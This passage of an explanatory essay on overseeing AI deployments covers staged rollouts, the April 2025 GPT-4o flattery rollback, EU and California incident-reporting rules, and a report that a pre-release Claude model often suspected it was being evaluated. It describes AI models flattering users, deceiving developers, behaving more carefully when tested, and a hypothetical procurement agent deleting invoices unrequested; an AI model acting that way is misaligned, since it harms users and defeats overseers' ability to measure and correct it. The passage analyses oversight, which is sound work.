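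Small stages still miss some problems. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would probably not appear among the first 15,000, but across 5,000 firms it would happen about 100 times a year. Each supplier would receive only two enquiries a day from the 50 firms, so this stage would not show what happens when 5,000 firms send 200 a day. The first customers may also be unusually careful people who volunteered because they like new software.

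A trial also helps little if nobody measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that its tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its release process included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after the update.

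### Incident reports

The law relies more on incident reports than on routine monitoring. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They submit a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

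SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

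These rules would cover few of the procurement agent's side effects, because even under the EU code, one firm's lost invoices are unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it to the model. They give the number of failures without the number of tasks. If reports double from 20 to 40 while use grows tenfold, the agent has probably become safer. An ecologist who waited for residents to report dead frogs would have the same problems, which is why monitoring plans include regular counts.

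### How AI differs from a road

An AI model may behave differently when it is being watched, unlike a frog observed by an ecologist. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

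A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe it is, and may act exactly as it would have anyway. It may also suspect a test during real work and behave carefully there too. But if a model can tell tests from real work and is more careful in tests, the forecast of its side effects will be too low however many tasks the testers run. More testing of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Records from real use are the best check on this, so monitoring after release matters even more for AI agents than for roads.

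If a forecast fails, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, as OpenAI's quick reversal in 2025 suggests. By contrast, four dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California were removed only in 2024, after about two decades of campaigning. Being able to reverse a decision quickly justifies a somewhat lighter study beforehand, provided that the developer monitors the model closely and will actually withdraw it if needed. Withdrawal would stop further deletions but would not recover the invoices that firms had already lost, and customers who had reorganised their purchasing around the agent would press the developer to keep it running.

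None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer monitor or correct the model. Publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, gives some warning about the larger ones, but each release is permanent. A developer that intends to publish the procurement agent's weights could first run the agent on its own servers for six months, and publish them only if the rate of unrequested deletions stayed within the forecast.
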